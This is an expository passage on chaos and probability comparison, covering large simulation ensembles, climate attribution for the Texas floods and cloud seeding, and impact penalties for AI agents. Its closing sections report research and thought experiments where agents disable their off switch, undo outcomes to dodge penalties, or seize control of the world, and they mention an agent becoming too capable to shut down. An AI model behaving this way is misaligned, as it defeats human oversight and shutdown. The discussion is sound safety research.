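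Even a simulation without numerical errors would not solve the engineer's problem, because a change in soil moisture also disturbs distant storms in the real atmosphere, though more slowly. The resulting differences would be real, but most would be different outcomes drawn from the same odds.

### Comparing two ensembles

The remedy is to compare how often an outcome occurs in two ensembles, one with the action and one under the baseline. Statisticians call these ensembles the arms of the comparison.

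1. Before running anything, write down the outcome, the place, the period and the baseline, for example "a severe storm in this town on 14 May, compared with the robot waiting".
2. Choose many starting states that fit what the agent could have known when it acted.
3. Run the model n times in each arm, using the same starting states in both.
4. Count the runs with a storm. Their shares of the total estimate p1 and p0, and the difference between the shares estimates the excess risk.
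5. Calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the runs in the two arms are independent, it is (p1 − p0) ± 1.96 × √[(p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)) / n].
6. Use a stricter threshold if the comparison covers several places or outcomes.
7. Report the whole interval, including the largest increase in risk that the runs have not excluded.

Researchers at the University of Texas use an ensemble of this kind to study extreme weather. Panagopulos's *Quantifying Chaos* describes 2,500 simulations of the years 1979 to 2023, whose starting temperatures differ by less than a trillionth of a degree. Each simulation develops its own weather, but global warming has the same influence on all of them. The researchers can therefore distinguish a chance run of extreme weather from a change in the odds.

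The number of runs depends on how small a change one wants to detect. Conventionally, researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing an effect that does not exist and want an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does, known as 80 per cent power. The required number in each arm is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

where 1.96 reflects the 5 per cent and 0.84 the 80 per cent. To tell a probability of 1 per cent from one of 1.1 per cent,

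n = 7.85 × (0.010879 + 0.0099) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000

| Probability under the baseline | Probability with the action | Runs needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 16.5 million |

Whenever the action raises the risk of a storm by a tenth, the baseline arm must produce about 1,500 to 1,650 storms before the difference can be reliably detected. In the 50 runs of a typical weather forecast, a storm with a 1 per cent probability would most likely appear once or not at all. The interval for the excess risk would extend about 4 percentage points in each direction, forty times the effect. With 163,000 runs in each arm and an observed difference of 0.1 percentage points, the interval would run from 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points.

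The last row of the table matches the dangerous act discussed earlier, which raised a million people's yearly risk of accidental death from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000. A simulation that includes all the inhabitants provides a million observations a year, so about 17 simulated years in each arm would be enough if deaths are nearly independent. If icy winters raise everybody's risk together, the engineer needs more years. Even so, a change in a city's total is much easier to detect than a change on a single street corner.

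Testing every street corner separately also produces false alarms. An engineer who tests 100 independent places at the 5 per cent level should expect five apparent effects even if the action has no effect anywhere, and has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each place must pass at the 0.05 per cent level. This raises the number of runs needed from 163,000 to about 388,000. The correction is too strict if neighbouring places share the same weather, because their results are not independent. It also has to cover every outcome the engineer looked at, including those she leaves out of her report.

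### Pairing runs with common random numbers

Modellers can sometimes save runs by giving both arms the same luck. If X is the number of deaths in a run with the action and Y the number in a run without it, then

var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y)

The variance, var, measures how much a quantity fluctuates between runs, and the covariance, cov, measures how closely X and Y fluctuate together. If both runs contain the same icy winter and the same drunk drivers, the effects of the winter and the drivers mostly cancel out in the difference between X and Y.

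*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to disease models that simulate each person separately. These models use random numbers to decide who falls ill, who recovers and who meets whom. Most programs take all the numbers from one list, and modellers have tried to pair runs by using the same list in both. But once one run uses an extra number, everyone after that point gets a number that went to someone else in the other run. In a simulated city, a driver who brakes for the robot could use one extra number, and a stranger in another district could fall ill as a result. This effect, like the noise in the weather model, comes from the software alone.

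Klein and colleagues give each kind of decision its own list of random numbers and move to a new part of the list at each time step. Each simulated person reads from a fixed position. A newborn's position comes from a parent's random number, and whether one person infects another depends on a number calculated from both people's numbers. Adding one person to the simulation therefore no longer changes the random numbers everyone else draws.

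They tried the method on a programme that prevents deaths from severe bleeding after childbirth, in a simulated population of 100,000. When the programme reached a tenth of births, the method needed one thirty-eighth of the usual number of runs to estimate maternal deaths with the same precision. Unpaired runs sometimes showed the programme increasing these deaths, but paired runs never did. When the programme reached nine tenths of births, the method still needed a third of the usual number of runs, because the programme made the two arms very different.

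Perfect pairing would also make it much easier to tell 1 per cent from 1.1 per cent. Suppose the action adds a storm in one pair of runs in 1,000 and never prevents one. If six pairs differ, all in the same direction, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level. About 8,000 pairs give an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least six, compared with the 163,000 runs needed in each arm without pairing. This advantage disappears once the paired runs have fully diverged.

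| | Storm only with the action | Storm only under the baseline | Runs needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly paired | 0.1% of pairs | none | 8,000 |
| Fully diverged | 1.09% of pairs | 0.99% of pairs | 163,000 |

Klein and colleagues observed this loss in a model of HIV when they compared continuing a circumcision programme for five years with stopping it. Pairing reduced the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 five years after the choice, 2.3 after 20 years and 1.4 after 50 years. If unpaired runs are uncorrelated, these factors imply that the correlation within a pair fell from about 0.96 to 0.57 and then to 0.29. By then, the programme had affected most people in the simulation.

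Pairing is therefore most useful in the first minutes, when the question is whether the robot will hit a cyclist. For effects months later, pairing doesn't make the estimate worse, but it no longer reduces the number of runs needed.

Klein and colleagues recommend their method partly because it allows comparisons person by person, and every remaining difference is due to a real mechanism in the model. But redrawn outcomes also have real mechanisms. Even in a perfectly paired simulation of the city, the pedestrian could survive in the run without the crossing and die in the run with it, through an unbroken chain of delayed cars. Klein and colleagues found a few pairs in which continuing the HIV programme led to more infections, which they attribute to similar chains of events. An engineer who uses common random numbers therefore still has to compare frequencies to tell whether the crossing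 changed the odds.

### When no catastrophe appears in any run

Even a large ensemble may not contain a single case of a rare catastrophe. If an event has probability p in each run, the chance that it does not occur in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after 1,000 runs without a catastrophe, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability is below about 3 in 1,000.

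Suppose neither arm of 10,000 runs contains a fatal collision. The engineer has found no difference, but each crossing could still carry a risk of 3 in 10,000. At that risk, a fleet making ten million crossings a year would kill 3,000 people annually. To show that the risk per crossing is below one in a million, she would need about three million runs without a death.

Even the ensemble in Texas, which is very large for climate science, has the same limitation. Its 2,500 runs of 44 years contain 110,000 years of weather, so a storm that strikes on average once in 1,000 years should appear about 110 times. If each year counts as an independent trial, comparing two ensembles of this size would reliably reveal an increase in the storm's yearly probability only if the increase were about 40 per cent or more. Revealing a 10 per cent increase would require ensembles 15 times as large.

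An action may therefore change the odds of a rare catastrophe even when no effect is detected, so other evidence is needed as well. One approach is to count more frequent events that precede the catastrophe, such as near misses at a junction or high water behind a dam, and estimate separately how often they lead to disaster. Another is to check whether the action leaves behind something that could keep changing the odds. Disabling a traffic light does, even if a short simulation contains no crash, but delaying a car by one second leaves no lasting danger that anyone can identify.

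### How much of a risk is due to warming?

Climate scientists compare probabilities in the same way when they ask whether greenhouse gases contributed to a flood or heatwave. They choose a threshold, such as a certain amount of rain in a day, and estimate how often the weather exceeds it in today's climate and in a climate without the added gases. The *fraction of attributable risk* is

FAR = 1 − p0/p1

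If warming has raised the yearly probability of a flood from 1 to 2 per cent, the fraction of the risk attributable to warming is one half. The same measure gave 1/11 for the act that raised accident deaths from 100 to 110.

In 2016, Hannart and colleagues gave this fraction a causal reading, as the probability of necessity. The groups introduced earlier show when this is correct. H is the probability that the harm occurs only if the agent acts, and S the probability that it occurs only under the baseline. Since H − S = p1 − p0,

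H/p1 = (1 − p0/p1) + S/p1

The left side is the probability of necessity. It equals the fraction of attributable risk only if S is zero, meaning that warming never prevents a flood that would otherwise have happened.

Chaos makes this assumption untenable over decades for a flood in a particular place and year. If the storms in the warmer and cooler histories are independent, warming causes the flood in 198 of every 10,000 pairs of histories and prevents it in 98. The probability of necessity is then 99 per cent, mostly because the flood is rare, as in the example of the million people. The fraction of attributable risk is 50 per cent, and it is the better guide to how warming has changed the danger, as long as nobody reads it as the chance that this flood would not have happened without warming.

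In July 2026, devastating rain hit parts of Texas where similar storms had struck a year before. KUT News' *Climate scientists have predicted greater flooding in Texas for decades* (2026) quotes Shel Winkley, a meteorologist at Climate Central, as saying, "We're not saying that our warming climate caused these floods", but he added that warming makes them more likely. The article also cites a 2024 report by the Office of the State Climatologist of Texas, which found that extreme rainstorms had increased by up to 15 per cent compared with the late twentieth century. The office projected an increase of 20 per cent by 2036, which would more than double the previous odds of extreme rainfall. KUT News describes the 20 per cent as an increase in frequency, but a 20 per cent increase in frequency would not double the odds. The two figures are consistent if storms bring 20 per cent more rain. If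 the odds double, the fraction of attributable risk is one half.

### Storylines and forecasts

Some climate scientists prefer a *storyline* approach, in which they take the weather pattern as given and estimate how warming changed its effects. Winkley's figure of about 4 per cent more rain for each degree of warming, which fits degrees Fahrenheit, suits this approach. If warming made the air two degrees hotter, a storm that dropped 13 inches of rain would have dropped about 12 without it. This method leaves out any effect of warming on the weather pattern itself. Researchers can therefore learn how much worse warming made the storm, but not whether such storms have become more or less frequent.

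A *forecast-based* approach starts its simulations a few days before the event. Researchers take a weather model that forecast the event well and run one ensemble from the observed conditions and another with a cooler ocean and less carbon dioxide. They need far fewer runs because the event is still within the predictability horizon and so appears in a large share of them. If they start a day ahead, nearly every run contains the same storm and the result resembles a storyline, whereas if they start a month ahead, the storm is one of many possible outcomes and they are again comparing long-run frequencies.

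For a short-lived action such as the robot's crossing, the starting date should be the moment of the choice. Starting later and holding the weather or traffic fixed would hide some of the action's effects. For example, an engineer who treats a crowded junction as fixed cannot discover that the robots' routes caused the crowding.

### Did cloud seeding cause the Texas floods of July 2025?

Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded in central Texas after more than a foot of rain. The flooding had killed at least 89 people by 7 July, according to Insurance Journal's *Misinformation on Cloud Seeding Swirls After Deadly Texas Floods* (2025). Many people on social media blamed Rainmaker, a company that sprays silver iodide into clouds to increase rainfall. Rainmaker had worked in the region on 2 July, using 70 grams of silver iodide more than 100 miles from the flood, according to *Washington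 Post* figures cited in MS NOW's *The EPA is trying to fight cloud seeding conspiracy theories*.

Meteorologists used what they know about how cloud seeding works to judge whether it had contributed to the Texas flood. Seeding usually produces rain within half an hour if it produces any, according to fact sheets cited in EBU's *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods*. Czopek (2025) reports in *Naturally occurring rainfall caused deadly Texas flooding, not a corporation's cloud seeding* that the two clouds Rainmaker seeded had disappeared by four o'clock on the afternoon it seeded them. The rain on 4 July came from the remnants of Tropical Storm Barry. Seeding also adds little rain even where it works. KSAT (2025), a television station in San Antonio, calculated that seeding the flood-producing storm itself might have accounted for 1.5 of the 13 inches that fell.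 Scientists consulted by Science Feedback concluded that the seeding had effectively zero influence on the flood. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation later investigated and found that the operation had not contributed to the flood, according to SlashGear's *Engineer Says 'It's Critically Important' The US Invests Heavily In Weather Modification*.

These answers give good reason to think that the seeding neither added water to the flood nor made a flood more likely. But they do not show that the same flood would have happened without it. Studies summarised by the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig found that, where thunderstorms are active, small differences in the air can completely rearrange the clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The seeding might therefore have changed which valley got the heaviest rain two days later, but so might every aircraft that crossed Texas on 2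 July. The MS NOW column compares blaming Rainmaker to blaming a butterfly in Brazil, which illustrates this kind of dependence well.

In principle, researchers could test the claim by running two ensembles from 2 July, one with the seeded clouds and one without, and counting the runs in which ten inches of rain fall on the upper Guadalupe. If the probability was 5 per cent without seeding, they would need about 31,000 runs in each ensemble to detect an increase to 5.5 per cent. A physical argument takes much less work. Seeding affects suitable clouds only briefly, and the seeded clouds were gone two days before the flood, so there was no known way for seeding to make heavy rain over the Guadalupe more likely.

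Even a direct effect of seeding is hard to measure. The MS NOW column cites a US Government Accountability Office review in which estimates of the additional rain ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. KSAT gives natural variability as the reason, since nobody knows how much rain an individual cloud would have produced without seeding. Warming, by contrast, has a known and lasting effect on how much moisture the air can hold. Science Feedback could therefore reject seeding as a cause and still conclude that warming makes such rain more likely globally.

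### AI weather models and the missing butterfly effect

The ensembles needed to settle such questions now take much less computing, because AI models trained on past weather can replace much of the physical calculation. Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether one of these models, Pangu-Weather, reproduces the butterfly effect. They started several forecasts for 26 June 2021 from conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. They did the same with ICON, a conventional physics-based model, and measured the spread by how much the winds varied between runs.

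In ICON, the spread grew extremely fast in the first hours and then more slowly. In Pangu, it grew at nearly the same slow rate whether the starting differences were tiny or realistic. After three days, Pangu's spread was about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Since this measure uses squared wind speeds, the typical difference in wind was about 300 times too small. If Pangu were right, better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

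*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to six AI models of different designs. None reproduced the effect consistently. Pangu and Aurora showed no fast early growth. GraphCast and some others did, but it came from numerical noise scattered evenly over the map, not from growth in regions of heavy rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when the models ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. By the paper's measure, ICON implied a limit of 12 to 13 days for weather prediction, while GraphCast implied about 15 days on a graphics processor and 17 on an ordinary one.

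Selz and Craig suspect the training data, which are estimates of past weather with errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test. The models therefore had no opportunity to learn how such small differences grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose a more specific cause, the coarse-graining of the data, which removes small and fast motions. They trained 12 identical networks on a simplified atmosphere, with more or less detail in the data. Networks trained on data that included the small scales showed growth like the butterfly effect, but those trained on complete data forecast the large scales about seven times worse. Pangu behaves similarly. The version that advances a day at a time makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days and has no butterfly effect. The version that advances an hour at a time shows something like it, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

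Newer models produce a whole ensemble from a single starting state by adding random noise. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them with the conventional ensemble of the European weather centre. For patterns thousands of kilometres wide, the spread was realistic within about 12 hours, and in all four models the uncertainty moved from small scales to larger ones over time. But the models had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales. In the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, the spread at scales of about 400 km started more than ten times too small and remained too small.

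This failure matters little for everyday forecasting. Sidik (2023) points out in *AI meets its match* that measurement errors are still large enough to hide the butterfly effect. When the starting errors are realistic, the AI models' uncertainty also grows at about the right rate. The failure matters more if engineers use a *world model*, which predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, to compare two almost identical starting states. If the model lacks a butterfly effect, the robot's crossing may appear to have no influence on next month's storms. This might suit an engineer who wants to ignore redrawn outcomes, but the same model can also show changes in the odds that aren't real.

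In the doubling model of weather described earlier, the crossing lowered the chance of a storm on day 7.5 from 94 per cent to zero, but by day 15 the chance was 3 per cent whether or not the robot crossed. A learned model in which differences doubled only half as often would give day 15 the odds that the true system has on day 7.5. The engineer would conclude that the crossing had almost certainly prevented a storm on day 15, although it had not changed the odds. With other starting values, the same error would make the crossing seem to cause a storm. More runs would not correct the error, because they would only make the estimate of the model's wrong probability more precise.

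An engineer can detect some of these errors before using a world model. She can run two ensembles with the same action and check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, that would reveal a fault in how the software adds noise. She can also compare the model's probabilities with how often events occur at each forecast range. If the model gives a chance of nearly 0 or 100 per cent for events that nobody can predict so far ahead, its uncertainty is growing too slowly.

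These checks do not show whether the model responds correctly to a lasting change. A model trained on past traffic could accurately predict the usual number of crashes but not how many more would follow if a robot disabled a traffic light. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to a similar weakness in simplified climate models learned from data. When some variables were missing from the training data, the models failed to reproduce how the system responds to an outside influence. AI weather models also have trouble forecasting extremes more severe than any in their training data. An engineer therefore has to test a world model on known interventions, such as past signal failures, and compare the predicted change in the number of crashes with the actual change.

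Where the probabilities are reliable, models that need little computation make large ensembles practical. Selz and Craig's five three-day runs of ICON at its finest resolution used 1.3 million hours of processor time, while a Pangu experiment used 16 hours. If that experiment also consisted of five runs, 163,000 three-day Pangu runs in each of two arms would take about a million hours in total, less than the five ICON runs took.

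## How do impact measures for AI agents handle chaotic effects?

An engineer can use a large ensemble to find out how an action changes the odds of a harm, but an agent that chooses its own actions has to allow for such changes while it works. Many AI agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. If a designer rewards a robot only for fast deliveries, the reward doesn't account for damage to flower pots or parked bicycles, and she cannot list everything the robot might damage. An *impact measure* is a penalty on how much an agent changes the world compared with a baseline, and ideally it protects even the things that nobody thought to list.

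Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step a total reward of

r − β · d(current state; baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the two states differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Knocking over a vase to cross a room faster saves the agent too little time to be worth the penalty. If the task is to make an omelette, the agent has to break eggs, but the reward outweighs the penalty.

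### Penalties that count every detail

Suppose d counts the air molecules that are not where they would have been if the robot had waited. A month after the robot crosses a street or bursts a dam, practically every molecule in the atmosphere is somewhere else. Both actions receive the maximum penalty, so the penalty cannot influence the choice between them. It is the same for doing anything other than waiting. If the penalty exceeds the value of every delivery, the robot never leaves its depot. If a delivery is worth more than the penalty, the robot sets out, and bursting dams after that does not increase the penalty.

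The entry *low impact* on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, calls a related failure "chaotic permissiveness". If everything an agent does disturbs the whole atmosphere, the impact penalty gives it no reason to avoid causing a hurricane where it wants one. The entry also warns that this failure may appear late. An agent with a crude model of the world looks careful in tests because it predicts that most of its actions will leave most things unchanged. Once its model improves enough to predict that every action affects everything, the penalty stops restraining it, and by then the agent may be too capable for anyone to shut down.

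A penalty on change can also give an agent a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. In one example from *low impact*, an agent sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions will no longer disturb the weather. Another agent cures cancer and then offsets the cure to keep the yearly number of deaths constant.

Krakovna and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a simulated sushi restaurant a few squares wide. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent has to reach a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. The experimenters first used the starting state as the baseline. One measure was based only on how hard it would be to return to that state. Returning was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence on the agent's behaviour.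 Two finer measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, did respond to the agent's choices, but they led it to take the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

### Why comparing probabilities is not enough

Since a redrawn storm is as likely with the action as without it, a designer might compare probabilities instead of single histories. The usual measure of how far two distributions P and Q differ is the total variation distance:

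TV(P, Q) = maximum over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a storm occurs, it equals the size of the excess risk, |p1 − p0|.

However, if A may be any set of exact states, this distance never shrinks under deterministic laws that one can also run backwards, such as those of classical mechanics. Let T be the rule that carries the world forward by some length of time. The event A occurs at the end of that time exactly when the world started in the set T⁻¹(A), which contains all the states that T carries into A. Therefore

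P_later(A) − Q_later(A) = P_start(T⁻¹(A)) − Q_start(T⁻¹(A))

Because T maps starting states to later states reversibly, sets of starting states and sets of later states correspond one to one. The distance between the robot's two options, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of states, is therefore the same at both times. When the robot chooses, the states in which it is in the road do not overlap with those in which it is at the kerb, so the distance is 1 and remains 1 forever. Friction does not reduce it, because friction only turns the difference into slightly different motions of molecules. Genuine randomness could reduce the distance but never increase it.

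The doubling model of weather described earlier escapes this result only because it is irreversible. Both 0.1 and 0.6 lead to 0.2, so the model forgets which of them it came from. The *baker's map* keeps the lost information in a second coordinate. It treats a square as a piece of dough, rolls it out to twice the width and half the height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right-hand piece on top of the left:

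(x, y) → (2x, y/2) if x is below ½

(x, y) → (2x − 1, (y + 1)/2) if x is ½ or more

Suppose the world starts in the left half of the square if the robot crosses and in the right half if it waits, with all points in that half equally likely. The first step turns the left half into the bottom half and the right half into the top half. Each later step cuts the height of the stripes in half and doubles their number. An observer whose instruments divide the square into an 8-by-8 grid sees only which of the 64 cells the world is in.

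| Steps | Where the world can be if the robot crosses | Distance between exact distributions | Distance on the 8-by-8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left half | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 stripe, 1/2 high | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 stripes, 1/4 high | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 stripes, 1/8 high | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 stripes, 1/16 high | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 512 stripes, 1/1,024 high | 1 | 0 |

After three steps, each stripe fills exactly one row of the grid, so the observer can still tell from any cell what the robot did. After four steps, each cell contains one stripe from each distribution, so each of the 64 cells has a probability of 1/64 whether the robot crossed or waited. The change is abrupt because the stripes fit the grid. In most systems, the distance between the two distributions would fall more gradually.

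The two distributions can become equal only under *coarse-graining*, which describes a system by a few aggregate variables instead of its exact state. A finer grid only slightly delays the point at which they become equal, just as better instruments only slightly extend weather forecasts. Even with about a billion rows, the observer could tell the distributions apart for only thirty steps.

The variables also have to be simple. If the stripes are numbered from the bottom, whether the world is in an odd or an even one separates the two distributions perfectly after any number of steps. No weather station measures anything like this, but a designer who searched by computer for the variables that reveal most about the robot's choice would be looking for exactly this kind of variable. Park criticises the philosopher Barry Loewer for describing the butterfly effect as a change in the probability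 of a storm. Park is right about storms as people ordinarily describe them, though the flap does change the probability of other, very finely specified events.

A real change in the odds remains detectable after coarse-graining. If an action permanently raises a town's daily risk of a storm from 3 to 6 per cent, the distance between the distributions over "storm" and "no storm" with and without the action remains 0.03, however much time passes.

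### Billions of coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, apply coarse-graining to the whole world. They imagine an AI that starts only if a signal gets through a wire, which it almost always does. The baseline is the world in which the signal fails. The AI maximises u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. If the AI compared exact worlds, each world would either contain the running AI or not, so it would have probability zero under one of the two conditions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard way of comparing distributions, would then be infinite.

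They therefore describe each world w by a list of values, V_w, for millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One possible penalty is then

R = maximum over w of |P(V_w | AI on) − P(V_w | AI off)|

The list of variables only has to be long and varied enough that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them, and no single variable has to matter to anyone. The designers choose the variables and leave out any that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its electricity use.

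An AI may change which storms occur beyond the predictability horizon, but the probability of a given storm is the same with or without the AI, so R does not count the change. Armstrong and Levinstein want to ignore some earlier effects as well. In their example, an AI serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the breakfast decides a very close election. They do not consider this a high impact, because many small things could have swung such an election. Their formula gives the same result only if the AI cannot predict how the voter will respond to apricots. If it can, the probability of each election result differs with and without the AI, and R counts the difference.

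The formula is much worse at detecting a real rise in the risk of storms. Suppose 1,000 towns each have an independent 3 per cent risk of a storm on a given day, and one variable per town records whether a storm occurs. R compares whole combinations of values, and even the most probable combination, no storm anywhere, has a probability of only 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 6 in 100 trillion. If the AI doubles the risk in every town, the expected number of storms rises from 30 to 60, but R cannot exceed that probability. If the AI instead forces the world into one particular combination, that combination's probability and R both rise to nearly 1. The formula is therefore suited to detecting the danger that most concerns Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI that takes control and optimises everything for its own goal.

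A designer can correct this by comparing the variables one at a time, which gives 0.03 for each town, or by comparing the total number of storms, for which the total variation distance is about 0.98. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum might work. The choice of formula determines whether the penalty detects a diffuse danger, so designers need to choose it as carefully as they choose the variables.

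They also suggest measuring impact by how easily someone could later tell whether the AI had been running. An ideal reasoner receives a random sample of facts about the world 50 years later. The larger the sample she needs before one answer becomes ten times as likely as the other, the smaller the impact. They concede that a reasoner with unlimited powers and access to every fact might always be able to tell. In the baker's map, one exact measurement would be enough. This test therefore also depends on how precisely the facts describe the world.

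The Arbital entry raises the objection that any rule that counts only foreseeable effects might allow an AI to release poison as long as nobody knows who will be hurt. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem, because the poison raises the yearly number of deaths whoever the victims are. But a penalty on any change in that number would also penalise a cure for cancer. To penalise only the poison, the designer has to specify which changes are harmful, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

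Comparing probabilities can also hide harm when several agents are ready to do the same thing. *Low impact* credits Armstrong with an example in which two AIs share a task and each would take over if the other stopped. Each therefore calculates that its own inaction would change almost nothing, although together they change a lot. The excess risk is zero here, as it is for a redrawn storm. Paired simulations would distinguish the two cases, because the harm occurs in the same runs whether or not one of the AIs acts, while redrawn storms occur in different runs. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss the related danger that many low-impact AIs could have a large combined effect, and propose making each AI indifferent to the existence of the others.

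### Relative reachability and its baseline

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what the agent can no longer bring about. Their *relative reachability* starts from R(x; y), which expresses how easily the agent could get from state x to state y. It is the highest average of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is usually slightly below 1. The penalty is

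d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s))

An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. If it breaks a hundred vases, it loses access to many more states, so the penalty is higher.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues then used the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. The agent now left the sushi alone, but it failed another test, which rewarded it for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so under several versions of the measure the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

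The *stepwise inaction* baseline removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt doesn't break it immediately, so Krakovna and colleagues simulate what follows in both cases, with the agent inactive from then on. In their experiments, an agent using relative reachability with this baseline neither confiscated the sushi nor returned the vase to the belt. The baseline can still fail when inaction is dangerous. On a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent driving it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

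None of these baselines solves chaos. If the states include every air molecule, a robot that has crossed the street can never reach any state it could have reached after waiting, because it cannot put all the molecules back. It would lose access to exactly as many states by bursting a dam. If the states are coarse, a passing storm makes nothing permanently unreachable, but a death does, because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the pedestrian is alive. A simulation of one exact history with the crossing and one without it would penalize the robot for her death. It would not give the robot credit for the person who survived, because the formula doesn't count gains.

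The designer can compare the runs pair by pair and average the differences, or average each set of runs and then compare the averages. This choice determines whether the measure counts redrawn outcomes. The table applies both methods to one town's storm risk, assuming that the paired runs have fully diverged.

| | Risk stays at 3% | Risk rises from 3% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Compare pairs of runs, then average | 5.8% | 8.6% |
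| Average each set of runs, then compare | 0% | 3% |

The second method ignores redrawn storms and measures the actual change in risk. The competing rules for the two revolvers differed by the same choice of order. Krakovna and colleagues' method for calculating effects after each action assumes a deterministic environment. Each side of the comparison then has only one run, so the order makes no difference. Anyone extending the measure to uncertain outcomes has to choose the second method's order deliberately.

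Even then, relative reachability does not measure the probability of harm. Suppose the robot disables a traffic light that somebody will repair after 30 days, and γ is 0.99 per day. The reachability of a state with a working light falls from 1 to 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. The penalty depends on how long the repair takes and on how many states include a working light, so it would be the same in a quiet lane as at a junction where the failure is likely to kill somebody. The penalty can reflect a lasting rise in the risk of storms only if the description of the state includes the cause of that rise.

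The designer chooses that description, and every state counts equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people's feedback could give some states more weight. They acknowledge that the exact calculation, which covers every pair of states, is impossible for anything much larger than the small grids they tested.

### What the agent could still achieve

A robot that damages expensive factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, including some that its designers have not thought of yet. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, build their measure, *attainable utility preservation*, on this observation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent does not pursue. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total that the agent could expect to collect if it took action a in state s and afterwards pursued only that reward, with later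 amounts discounted. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, then

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task. Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could have achieved by doing nothing. If an action destroys that ability completely, the agent pays λ.

The attainable-utility penalty covers gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch can collect every kind of reward for longer. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with total inaction as the baseline. The agent disabled the switch when the measure penalised only losses, but not when it also penalised gains. But penalising gains means that a robot that repairs a traffic light may be penalised for the improvement.

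Turner and colleagues tested their measure in five small grid worlds, where the agent could, for example, push a crate irretrievably into a corner or bump into a person. By default they used 30 auxiliary rewards with randomly chosen values. As few as five were enough to prevent side effects, although none of these rewards described one. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes together with the ability to achieve others.

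If the agent's model treats the details of the weather as unknown, this penalty does not increase when an action chaotically changes which storms occur. Each Q is an average over what the agent does not know, so the formula correctly averages over the possible weather before it subtracts one Q from the other.

Random auxiliary rewards are less promising outside a grid world. A reward chosen at random over the exact states of a city would mostly depend on the arrangement of air molecules. The robot cannot control that arrangement whether it crosses or waits, so changes in its ability to collect the reward would reveal little about storms or broken traffic lights. The designer would have to define the rewards over coarser variables, which she would again have to choose.

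Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point for each day without a storm, and an action permanently raises the daily risk of a storm from 3 to 6 per cent. The robot could then expect 0.94 points a day instead of 0.97, a loss of 3.1 per cent. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is about 0.02. A delivery worth 1 point easily outweighs that, even though the action doubles the expected number of storms. If the storms hit a distant town and no auxiliary reward depends on that town, there is no penalty, because the measure counts harm only to the extent that it affects what the agent itself could achieve.

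It can also underestimate delayed effects. In one of the grid worlds, the episode ends unless the agent disables its off switch within two steps. With an auxiliary reward of one point for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch at once would be worth 1/(1 − γ) points, or 250 at the default γ of 0.996. An agent that stays inactive is shut down, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be close to 250. But Q is calculated as if the agent, after one idle step, will pursue the auxiliary reward and so disable the switch anyway. The calculated difference is therefore only 1 point, and agents trained this way failed the test.

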